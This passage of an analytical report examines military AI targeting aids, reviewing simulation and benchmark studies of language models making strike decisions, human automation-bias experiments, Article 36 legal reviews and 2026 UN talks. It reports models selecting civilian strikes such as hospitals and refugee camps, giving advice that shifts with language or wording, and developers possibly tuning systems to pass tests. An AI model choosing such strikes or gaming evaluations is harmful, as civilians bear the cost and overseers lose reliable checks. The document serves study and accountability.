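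The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary proposes a stricter rule. If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the system would be suspended in comparable missions while independent reviewers examined the data and the approval process. The Pentagon would also have to explain the system's role publicly. The rule would have applied within days of the Minab strike, when Maven was supporting attacks across Iran. The data review would matter more than the suspension, because suspending the software would not have corrected the database, and staff working by hand from the same records could have repeated the mistake.

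## What do tests of language models and human operators show?

The reports on Lavender and Maven can't show what the same staff would have decided without the software. In an experiment, researchers can change one thing at a time, such as the model, the wording or the source of the advice, and see whether the decision changes. But their subjects choose from menus or answer questionnaires, with no lives at stake.

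### A simulated air war

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested which targets three general language models select in a simulated air conflict. In each simulation, one model played six fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per country each turn from a list of 30. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model (GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1), setting ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. The scenario was otherwise the same.

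Half of the actions were strikes. Five were on military targets such as an airbase, five on dual-use targets such as a bridge or a power station, and five on civilian targets: an airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian strike a fixed casualty value, equal to the average toll of three real attacks from the previous ten years. Dual-use values run from 5 for a bridge to 30 for a railway station, and civilian values from 64 for the airport to 221 for the city.

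| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with any civilian strike | About 2 in 3 | About 1 in 3 | About 1 in 6 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |
| Average casualty value, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average casualty value, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

The models avoided civilian targets most of the time, but all three selected at least one civilian strike in some simulations, and a filter should let none through. Six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, and a program choosing at random would have picked about 42 civilian strikes. LLaMA-3.1 was clearly more likely than the other two models to select at least one civilian strike. The differences in dual-use strikes were small enough to be chance.

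For GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5, the civilian strikes were concentrated in a minority of the simulations. For all three models, simulations with any civilian strikes had about five on average. The models therefore differed mainly in how often a simulation had any civilian strikes, and less in how many followed the first. Retaliation may explain this pattern, because each country saw a summary of what the others had done.

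### What the measures capture

The count of civilian strikes tests distinction only in easy cases, where the menu names the target as a hospital or a refugee camp. It doesn't show how a model handles doubt about what a building is or whether a man is a fighter. The count of dual-use strikes is harder to interpret, since many such attacks are lawful. It shows how often a model chooses strikes that people must then judge for proportionality.

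Drinkall measures casualties by the average value of a model's dual-use and civilian strikes and by the highest value in each simulation. Neither measure tests proportionality, because the strikes have no score for military advantage. The average also depends heavily on distinction. Dual-use strikes have values of at most 30 and civilian strikes have values of at least 64, so it rises sharply when a model attacks more civilian targets. The average can also fall while total harm grows. One strike on a railway station gives an average of 30, while twenty strikes on power stations, at 10 each, give an average of 10 and a total of 200. Strikes on military targets have no casualty value, although civilians may live beside an airbase.

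Drinkall acknowledges that the models may have been more aggressive because about half the options on their menu were strikes, and he had no human players for comparison. Newer models have since replaced the three he tested. His results are better evidence that models differ and that harm can build up over a long simulation than they are evidence of how a current model would behave.

### Knowing a rule and keeping it

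Language models do very well when a task tests only the legal rule. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains 519 multiple-choice questions based on American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. GPT-4o answered 95.4% correctly and Gemini-2.5 answered 94.1%. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight models received 322 openly unlawful requests, such as for advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the requests, and GPT-4o refused more than 98%.

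GPT-4o selected civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. One reason is that even a low failure rate per decision can make a failure likely over a whole campaign. If a model had a 0.5% chance of choosing a civilian target at each of 252 independent decisions, it would do so at least once in 72% of simulations.

The multiple-choice questions also do not test the hardest part of proportionality. In one example, an attack with a significant military advantage would probably cause 15 civilian casualties. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions, so a model can choose it without deciding whether 15 casualties would be excessive. Johns and colleagues found that models were less reliable when a question required them to weigh competing values or apply proportionality under uncertainty.

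*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and required each model to draft a plan. Three language models then marked the plans against checklists written by military lawyers. The table shows how often the plans complied with the legal constraints.

| Models | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% |
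| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% |
| Three large open models | 75.6% to 82.2% |
| Three small models that run on a laptop | 31.0% to 38.5% |

Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations, attacks on protected sites for 27% and indiscriminate attacks on civilians for 19%. The strongest models mostly made mistakes in subtle proportionality cases, while the small ones often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Forces may want small models because they can run without a connection to a data centre. Engineers often compress such models by storing their numbers less precisely, which can change how often the models keep the rules. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B from 16 bits per number to 4, its compliance fell from 31% to 7.5%.

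The ranking may be unreliable. All three judges were also contestants, and they came first, second and fourth. The models also seem to have recognised some of the anonymised wars, since the three commercial models refused scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused equally violent ones from the former Soviet Union.

### Does stating the rule change the answer?

Li and colleagues compared five models with and without explicit reasoning, in which the model works through the problem before giving its plan. With reasoning, compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points, and violations by Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 8% to 5.5%. The written reasoning more often mentioned legal constraints, such as whether a site was protected. Li and colleagues suggest instructing models to list three legal constraints before recommending anything, which would be easy to try. They did not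 run their scenarios with and without written rules of engagement, which would have been the most direct test.

They also tested whether written criteria help a model judge someone else's plan. With the lawyers' checklists, five models agreed with human experts on 88.9% of 27 cases. Without them, agreement fell to 71.1%, and the models wrongly judged 20% of the lawful plans unlawful, compared with 6.2% with the checklists. The difference in agreement is about five cases out of 27, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The checklists also contained more than the treaty does. For proportionality, the lawyers had used past cases to turn the comparison of harm and advantage into specific items, so some of the gain may have come from judgements the lawyers had already made.

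### Are the choices stable?

Comparing regions in Drinkall's simulations is a simple test of stability, because only the setting changed. Strikes on civilian targets did not differ reliably between regions, but Gemini-2.5 selected 1.82 times as many strikes on dual-use targets in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, and 1.56 times as many in Eastern Europe. LLaMA-3.1 selected 1.48 times as many in Eastern Europe as in the South China Sea. GPT-4o's differences could be due to chance. These ratios are rough, because there were only ten simulations per model in each region. Even so, doctrine gives no reason to strike more dual-use targets, such as power stations, when only the place name changes.

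The language of the prompt can also change a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), models decided whether to launch nuclear weapons when their side was already dominant. Claude Sonnet never recommended a launch in French or Japanese, and Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended one in 13% of Japanese runs. Launch recommendations were more common in English. In French, Claude's reasons mostly concerned excess, while in Japanese they often concerned the people who would die. Allies using the same model in different languages could therefore get different advice about the same situation.

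Older models were also sensitive to ordinary rewording. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) gives examples of paired answers to reworded prompts, with inconsistency scores from 0.15 to 0.83. Other answers are more stable. *Poli-Bias* (2026) describes a strike on an apartment building that targeted one suspected militant and killed 106 civilians, and swaps the attacker and the victims. The model called the attack a severe violation whether Saudi Arabia or Yemen carried it out, but it also questioned the scenario's premise when Yemen was the attacker. This extreme example doesn't show whether the verdict would stay the same in a closer case.

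Missing facts may be more dangerous than new wording. When Li and colleagues removed more than 40% of a scenario, models often based the decision only on what was left. For example, if troop numbers remained but the distance to civilians was gone, they frequently compared only the troop numbers. American doctrine, by contrast, requires staff to treat a building of unknown function as protected.

### How people respond to advice

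Researchers call it automation bias when people rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion when people reject its advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right, and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in training.

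Participants changed their answers after 23% of the suggestions. For AI suggestions, the predicted rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with some, and 16% among those with the most. People with some background thus deferred most, though the differences are modest. Many of the suggestions were right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Participants had identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly during practice, hardly better than tossing a coin, so it made sense for them to listen to a well-tested adviser.

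In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
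| Predicted share of switches when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were therefore less than half as likely to be misled. They were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in training, whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain the gap between the two groups. The cadets were better at the task, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. They could not adjust for the three years between the surveys, during which AI became much more familiar.

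The risk of being misled is higher than these rates suggest, because they include cases where the participant's first answer was already wrong. If first answers were as accurate as in practice, wrong AI advice overturned right ones about 11% of the time for cadets and 35% for the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. It covers 1,592 rounds, and the 702 members of the public would have had about 1,560 easy rounds with AI advice in total, whether or not the AI agreed with them. Participants who were right and kept their answer would therefore count as averse.

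People deferred far more in a harder task. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 participants eight images in quick succession, each marked as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which mark it had carried. A robot gave a random opinion, and the participant decided whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. They were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so the prospect of killing made them more careful. But those who changed their answer were no more confident afterwards, which suggests they followed the robot while still in doubt.

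An obvious suggestion can even lead people to suspect someone they otherwise wouldn't. *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which nobody working alone picked person C as the terrorist, but 35% did after hearing that an AI had chosen C.

### Soldiers judging civilian harm

In laboratory tests, identification has a right answer. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is the closest study to a proportionality decision. Researchers built a realistic copy of a military targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when an attack would cause high collateral damage.

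This need not contradict the robot experiment. Someone who can't remember a picture has reason to hope that a machine can, but an officer can object to a high casualty estimate regardless of how well the machine recognises images. The officers may also have known more about such systems. Their aversion doesn't show that they judged well, though. De Wijze and colleagues found that experts disagreed widely even without a machine, so an experiment can show that advice changed a proportionality judgement, but it can't easily show whether the judgement got worse.

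In *Black Box Warfare*, features that explained the recommendations reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. This helps if the explanation reveals a weak source, but it would help less in a case like the Minab school, where an explanation could have cited an official database entry that was years out of date.

### How advice can change the rule

When an attack needs both a machine's nomination and a person's approval, the approval step prevents fewer mistaken attacks if the person defers to the machine. Suppose a system wrongly nominates 100 civilians, and an officer working alone would recognise 70 of them. If the officer drops half of those objections after seeing the machine's answer, he or she rejects only 35 of the nominations, even though a person still approves every attack, as the written procedure requires.

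Advice can also lower the certainty that an officer needs from other evidence. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports that people average a machine's judgement with their own. If the rule requires 90% certainty and the machine gives 98%, an officer who averages that figure with their own needs to be only 82% certain. If the officer and the machine both relied on the same drone video, averaging would count that evidence twice.

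Aversion to software advice changes the rule in the other direction. Suppose officers accept up to 10 expected casualties for a given target when a colleague recommends the attack, but only 6 when software does. The law does not make the acceptable harm depend on who or what proposed the attack. Civilians benefit in this case, but an equally averse officer might also ignore the software's correct warning that a building is full of people.

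The software can also cause errors by leaving out options. In the earlier example of four options, doctrine ruled out X, with 6 expected casualties, because Y offered a similar advantage with only 1. If the software shows the commander X but not Y, the commander can judge X's proportionality carefully and still miss the safer choice. Kahn and colleagues did not test this kind of error, because their participants could revise an answer only after receiving a suggestion.

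In the civilian experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after researchers removed it. If officers do the same, their later decisions will be poor evidence of the original rule, and a model trained on those decisions would learn the earlier model's errors.

### How far do the results carry over?

Military crews have made both kinds of mistake in real operations. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which three people died, partly because the Patriot missile system's automated identification failed and crews habitually relied on it. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that information under extreme stress. The experiments therefore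 address a real problem, though the rates they measure may not apply to a targeting staff.

Some differences suggest that trained staff would do better. They have more than a few seconds of experience with the task, and they can ask for another source or consult a lawyer. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not model real target identification. A model's suggestion to bomb a refugee camp would also have to clear a no-strike list and get a commander's approval.

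Other differences suggest that operators may defer more in war than in the experiments. In the aircraft experiments, the adviser was wrong about as often as it was right, whereas an army would field a system that is usually right. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation errors with consistently accurate systems. They have less reason to keep checking, so they are more likely to miss the rare mistake. Holbrook's participants could also take as long as they liked, while an Israeli officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each junior target in Gaza. An army's procedures can also require operators to defer to the system, in which case an individual's good judgement offers little protection.

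The samples are also limited. Only 45% of the invited cadets completed the survey, and all were at the start of their careers. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The Israeli participants are more like the people who use targeting aids, but no one would die from their decisions in the study.

Armies could get better evidence from exercises they already run. They could give two similar teams the same target files, show only one team the software's advice, and include some targets that are wrong in known ways, such as a school listed as a barracks. To measure how much the advice makes a team less careful, the software would need to be right about nearly all the other targets, which makes the test slow. If one file in fifty contains an error, a team has to process 1,000 files to encounter 20 errors.

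## Can a legal review under Article 36 detect a changed rule?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I gives states an occasion to test a targeting aid before anyone relies on it. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This process is called an Article 36 review. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only gives advice needs one, and almost any such software could pass a review that asked only the usual questions.

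### Who reviews weapons, and what they look at

The duty binds only parties to the Protocol. The United States and Israel, whose targeting systems are the best documented, are not parties. The ICRC's study of customary law does not list weapons review among its rules. Even so, the ICRC's 2006 *Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* says the requirement arguably applies to every state, because a state can hardly keep its other obligations without knowing what its weapons do.

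Few states are known to conduct reviews. In 2006 the ICRC could name fewer than ten, and most later counts are around twenty. Others may conduct them without saying so, since Article 36 does not require a state to publish its procedure or findings.

| State | Party to Protocol I? | Who conducts the review |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Lawyers in the armed services, under a Pentagon policy dating from 1974 |
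| United Kingdom | Yes | Military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre |
| Australia | Yes | The defence department's legal staff |
| Netherlands | Yes | A committee that advises the defence minister |

Under the ICRC's guide, a reviewer first checks whether a treaty bans the specific weapon, as one bans lasers designed to blind. The reviewer then applies general rules to determine whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, whether forces can aim it at a military objective and limit its effects, and whether it would do severe and lasting damage to the environment. The reviewer relies on technical specifications, test results and the weapon's planned use, including the doctrine and rules of engagement that will govern that use.

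States usually conduct legal reviews while they are buying a system. A briefing by the Stockholm institute SIPRI, listed by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), describes procurement as the phase when states conduct these reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. This is a good time to demand changes from a supplier, but it is hard to predict at that stage how a headquarters will use the software two years later, in a war nobody has planned for.

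### Is advice a means or method of warfare?

Official definitions of a weapon differ. The ICRC's guide reproduces a 2005 Australian instruction that counts "targeting devices" as weapons, and an American working definition that limits weapon systems to components with a direct injuring or damaging effect. Software that nominates people for attack plausibly fits the Australian definition but not the American one. A 2011 US Air Force instruction required legal review of software meant to disrupt or damage an adversary's computers, a description that doesn't fit a program that only ranks targets for the user's own staff.

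Lawyers who read Article 36 narrowly point out that a person decides whether to attack after receiving a recommendation. They argue that maps, binoculars and telephone directories also inform attacks, and that reviewing all of them would leave the few lawyers who do this work no time to review weapons. They add that the commander must verify the target however it was identified, so the law already covers bad advice.

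In an article on Article 36 that preceded her doctoral thesis, *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026), the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska argued for a broader reading of "means of warfare". She held that the term can include technology that carries no weapon if it is integral to military decisions and affects how an army applies the law. Work by Damian Copeland, an Australian military lawyer, supports a similar conclusion. He proposes that reviewers of autonomous weapons break a system into its functions and test each one that the law regulates, such as identifying a target. A decision-support system can perform the same function, and his reasoning does not depend on whether the software also fires.

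Research at SIPRI gives a practical reason to agree. Blanchard and Bruun find that autonomous weapons and decision-support systems can be hard to distinguish in practice, and that automation bias can lead users to approve a system's output passively. If an officer approves every name on a list, the output of the system that produced it determines who is attacked, much as an autonomous weapon's would. It would therefore be odd to require a legal review of the weapon but not of the system that produced the list.

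Copeland's approach also resolves the worry about maps and binoculars. A reviewer can ask whether the software makes a judgment that the law requires of the attacker, such as whether a man is a fighter or how many civilians are in a house. Lavender's ratings and the population model used in Gaza made such judgments, unlike a map.

Even on the narrow reading, the word "method" could bring the use of a targeting aid under Article 36. The ICRC's guide defines methods to include the ways forces use weapons under their doctrine, tactics and rules of engagement. Bombing people at home because a program has listed them is a way of using bombs, so it is a method whatever the program's own status. This argument is weak in practice because someone has to notice that the method is new, and headquarters staff who stop asking for a second source during a busy week are unlikely to think they have adopted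 a new method.

### Why the usual review fits badly

A reviewer judges the normal or expected use of a weapon. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, states need not foresee every misuse, since soldiers could misuse almost any weapon. This standard works reasonably well for a guided bomb. If half the bombs land within five metres of the aimpoint on a test range, the figure will usually be similar elsewhere, and reviewers can allow for weather and jamming.

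A learned targeting aid has no such stable figure, because its error rate changes with the district and the cut-off.

A more basic difficulty is that nearly every advisory system passes the minimum test in a review, which is whether forces could use it lawfully at all, because the user can ignore the advice. The classifier described earlier produced a list that was 35% civilians. An army could lawfully use that list to decide which files its analysts should read first, but it could not lawfully bomb everyone on it. A reviewer who approves the classifier without specifying how it may be used has approved both uses.

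The approval should therefore describe a use as well as a product. It might cover version 12 of a model for ordering analysts' files in two named districts, at a cut-off of 95% or higher, with an independent source supporting each nomination. If staff then use version 13, a cut-off of 80%, or no independent source, anyone with access to the records can see that they have gone outside the approved use.

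Human Rights Watch doubts that testing can supply enough information even for this. In its briefing for the UN exchanges of June 2026, it argues that armies are adopting AI faster than they can evaluate it, that mathematical proofs of reliability are hard to apply to probabilistic systems, and that simulations and field trials give only partial information. It concludes that an army that fields a system without understanding its behaviour cannot comply with the law. That seems right for software whose output leads directly to an attack, because the attacker then has no other basis to expect the target to be lawful. The conclusion is too strong for software that only ranks items on a reading list, where a bad ranking wastes time or delays the discovery of a target but doesn't by itself select anyone for attack.

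### When does a changed system need a new review?

The ICRC's guide calls for a new review when a modification alters a weapon's function. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), drafted a similar test. Under its *Rolling text* (2025), which later versions have replaced, states should review modifications with "a significant impact" on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. The draft concerned autonomous weapons, but the wording would suit a targeting aid equally well.

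The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, is more specific. An approved system needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, types of target or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Moving a model from one country to another would count as such a change even if the code stayed the same.

None of these texts specifies how much change is significant. Overall accuracy is a poor guide. Suppose an old and a new version each misjudge 200 of 10,000 test files, so both are 98% accurate. If only 50 of the errors are the same, the new version has corrected 150 mistakes and made 150 new ones. If most of the new mistakes concern people from one displaced community, the rule has changed for them even though overall accuracy has not. A reviewer has to compare the two versions' judgments file by file to detect this.

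Each update should also be compared with the last version a lawyer reviewed. If it is compared only with the version before it, and needs review only when it changes more than 2% of results, ten updates could each change 1% and together change up to 10% without triggering a review.

Full reviews can't keep up with frequent retraining. If developers retrain a model every week and a review takes three months, the lawyers will be about 13 versions behind. An army could instead run the same automated tests on every version and send it to a lawyer only when the results fall outside a preset range. Developers might learn to satisfy the tests, so the army would have to hide some of the test files from them and change those files from time to time.

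Changing the cut-off requires no new model, but it can matter more than retraining because a lower cut-off can add many civilians to the list. The experts' draft would have had states ensure that a system can't significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. This provision would not have helped with Lavender because, according to published accounts, officers moved the cut-off themselves. The simplest remedy is to approve a range of settings and treat any move outside it as a new method.

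### What a reviewer could test

Five tests would cover most of the ways in which a learned targeting aid could depart from the manual.

| Test | Evidence that would count | What secrecy keeps from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates by population and region | Wrong flags among people of known status, counted separately for each group and place | The known cases, which may reveal informants and surveillance methods |
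| Calibration of casualty predictions | Head counts or ground investigations for each type of site | The estimates for individual strikes |
| Response to doubt | Results for files with facts removed or contradicted | Real target files |
| Casualties spread over many strikes | Approvals and totals from a simulated campaign | Casualty limits and how many strikes took place under each |
| Changes to limits in use | Attempts to change the settings, and complete logs of past changes | Rules of engagement and the supplier's code |

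A review needs a separate error rate for each group because the overall rate can hide a high rate in one of them. Suppose testers run a system on 9,000 settled residents and 1,000 displaced people, all known to be civilians, and it wrongly flags 9 of the residents and 11 of the displaced people. The overall rate is 0.2%, which is under a ceiling of 0.5%. But the rate for displaced people is 1.1%, and in a town where they are half the civilian population, the overall rate would be 0.6% and the system would fail.

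Showing that an error rate is low also takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that a system wrongly flags fewer than 0.05% of civilians, testers would need to run it on about 6,000 known civilians without it flagging any of them. To show this separately for each of ten districts, they would need about 60,000. A state could tell outsiders a good deal, without identifying a source, by publishing only how many known civilians it had tested in each district and how many it had wrongly flagged.

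Casualty predictions can likewise be right on average but wrong for particular types of target. In an invented set of 100 strikes, the model predicts 4 casualties for each. Investigators find an average of 1 at the fifty warehouses and 7 at the fifty blocks of flats, so the overall average is 4, as predicted. But with a casualty limit of 5, all the strikes on flats should have gone to a higher authority, and none did. Before a war there are no strikes to examine, so a reviewer can test only the model's estimates of how many people are inside buildings, for example against head counts in towns where an exercise or a flood has emptied some of the houses. People hiding from bombardment behave differently, so an army would still have to repeat the test once fighting began.

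When the reviewer tests how the program handles doubt, the right result depends on the source of the doubt. The program should treat a building with no recorded function as protected every time, because this rule is a filter. If one such building gets through, the design is faulty, even if the program protects 99% of them. When evidence about a person is contradictory, the program should lower the score and show the user which reports conflict. The reviewer should also include some well-documented military targets, since a program that flagged nothing would pass every test of caution.

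Reviewers could borrow material for this from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. According to UNODA, UNIDIR has developed a field manual of realistic scenarios, with questions about the law for each, and ran workshops on them for delegates in 2026. The scenarios concern autonomous weapons, and reviewers would need unpublished variants in case a model had been trained on the public ones.

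The test of accumulated harm keeps the total expected casualties the same but divides them among different numbers of attacks. Forty expected casualties could come from one attack, from four attacks at 10 each or from forty at 1 each. If only attacks above a limit of 10 need referral, the single attack is the only one referred. A reviewer would record whether the software shows a running total and whether it recommends more attacks when each is expected to cause less harm. Lawyers don't agree on how the law treats harm across separate attacks, so the test has no agreed standard for passing. It does show a minister the total expected casualties that a command could approve in a month without referral, which the minister can accept or reject.

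To find out whether limits hold in use, the reviewer should log in as an ordinary officer and try to lower the cut-off, raise the casualty limit and switch off the no-strike check. Each attempt should fail, or at least require a second person and leave a log entry that the user can't delete. Every nomination should record the model's version and the settings in force when the system produced it. Even then, someone could export the list to a spreadsheet and sort it there, so the reviewer would also have to look at how staff work.

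An army can give its own lawyers clearance for these tests, so secrecy mostly prevents outsiders from checking the lawyers' work. A supplier, however, may refuse to show its code or training data even to its customer. The experts' draft encouraged states to share their review practices voluntarily, with allowances for national security and for "commercial restrictions on proprietary information". A state can deal with the commercial restrictions only while negotiating the contract, by buying the right to test every version.

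The tests can detect a lost filter or a shifted threshold if the manual or the orders in force state what the result should be. They are much weaker on proportionality, which usually has no official figure to test against.

### Legal advisers, orders and investigations

Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to have legal advisers available to commanders. An adviser sees the actual street, the hour and the intelligence on the particular man, which a peacetime reviewer can't, but needs the review to learn the error rate, which nobody can discover from a single file. An adviser who knows from the review that a flag is right only 65% of the time in this district will ask for more evidence, while one who sees only a high confidence score may not.

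Rules of engagement can turn a review's findings into orders, such as a minimum cut-off or a second source for every name. These orders take effect at once, unlike a software redesign. They are also easy to loosen, usually secret, and controlled by the same chain of command that wants more targets. According to published accounts, the change in Gaza was to the orders.

American policy on autonomous weapons comes closer to a standing safeguard. The Pentagon's directive requires systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve certain systems before development and again before use. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in an urgent military need. A larger gap is the directive's scope. It governs weapon systems, so it largely excludes software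 like Maven, which recommends targets to people. The House defence bill described earlier would close much of that gap.

An investigation after a strike is the only one of these checks that examines what happened. It comes too late for the victims, and it usually begins only after someone has reported harm. Investigators also need to know which version and settings of the targeting aid were in use, and nobody can reconstruct these if the system didn't record them.

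Investigators could also apply a principle from Human Rights Watch, that an army that chooses a faster method of attack should not be able to claim that the resulting lack of time made further checks infeasible. This is persuasive for planned attacks, where the army sets the pace, but less so when the enemy sets it, as when troops are under fire.

### Where the UN talks stand

States discuss military AI at the United Nations in two separate settings. In June 2026 they held informal exchanges in Geneva, under a General Assembly resolution, on AI in the military domain as a whole, including decision-support systems. Human Rights Watch asked states there for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions, and for a process to develop common good practice on testing, legal reviews and auditing. The exchanges created no obligations. A moratorium would have little effect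 without the states that already use such systems, and they have shown no sign of stopping. The request for common practice on reviews is more modest, because a state could adopt it without giving up any software.

The other setting, the CCW, has made more progress but covers less. On 4 September 2026 its expert group adopted a set of elements for a future instrument on autonomous weapons. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed to the text, intended as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on UN documents, the elements include human command, limits on targets, duration and area, and measures against biased data and automation bias.

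The treaty's review conference met from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with them.

| | Product | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Proposal by Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Decision | Document of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

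The United States argued that states could update a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. The seven states wanted to settle the remaining disputes in negotiations instead of discussing them again. The conference decided by consensus, so any one state could block a mandate to negotiate. The expert group will write the document and then recommend whether it should be binding.

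On 29 October, a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the treaty's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained, according to 日本時事新聞. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters halfway through the November conference.

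*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward, while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both the praise and the criticism are fair. The group's task has moved from assembling elements to drafting an instrument, but the states that most oppose binding rules can still prevent them in 2028.

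For targeting aids, the definition matters more than the timetable. The agreed text leaves out cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack decides on the specific target and the timing. According to a United Nations transcript of the experts' discussion, a system is still covered if a person chooses only a category of targets and the system picks the individual objects within it. But when software proposes a named man and an officer approves him, a person has formally chosen the target. Lavender and Maven, as publicly described, would therefore fall outside the definition. The definition does not appear to settle whether a 20-second approval counts as a decision.

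Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for states: include decision-support systems in the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process for them, or take no specific approach. The first option would now mean reopening a definition that took years to agree, in a body where a single objection can block that. A separate process could build on the June exchanges and start small, for example with a shared list of changes that require a new review. Under the third option, a targeting aid would get a legal review only if a state's own definition of a weapon, means or method of warfare included it.
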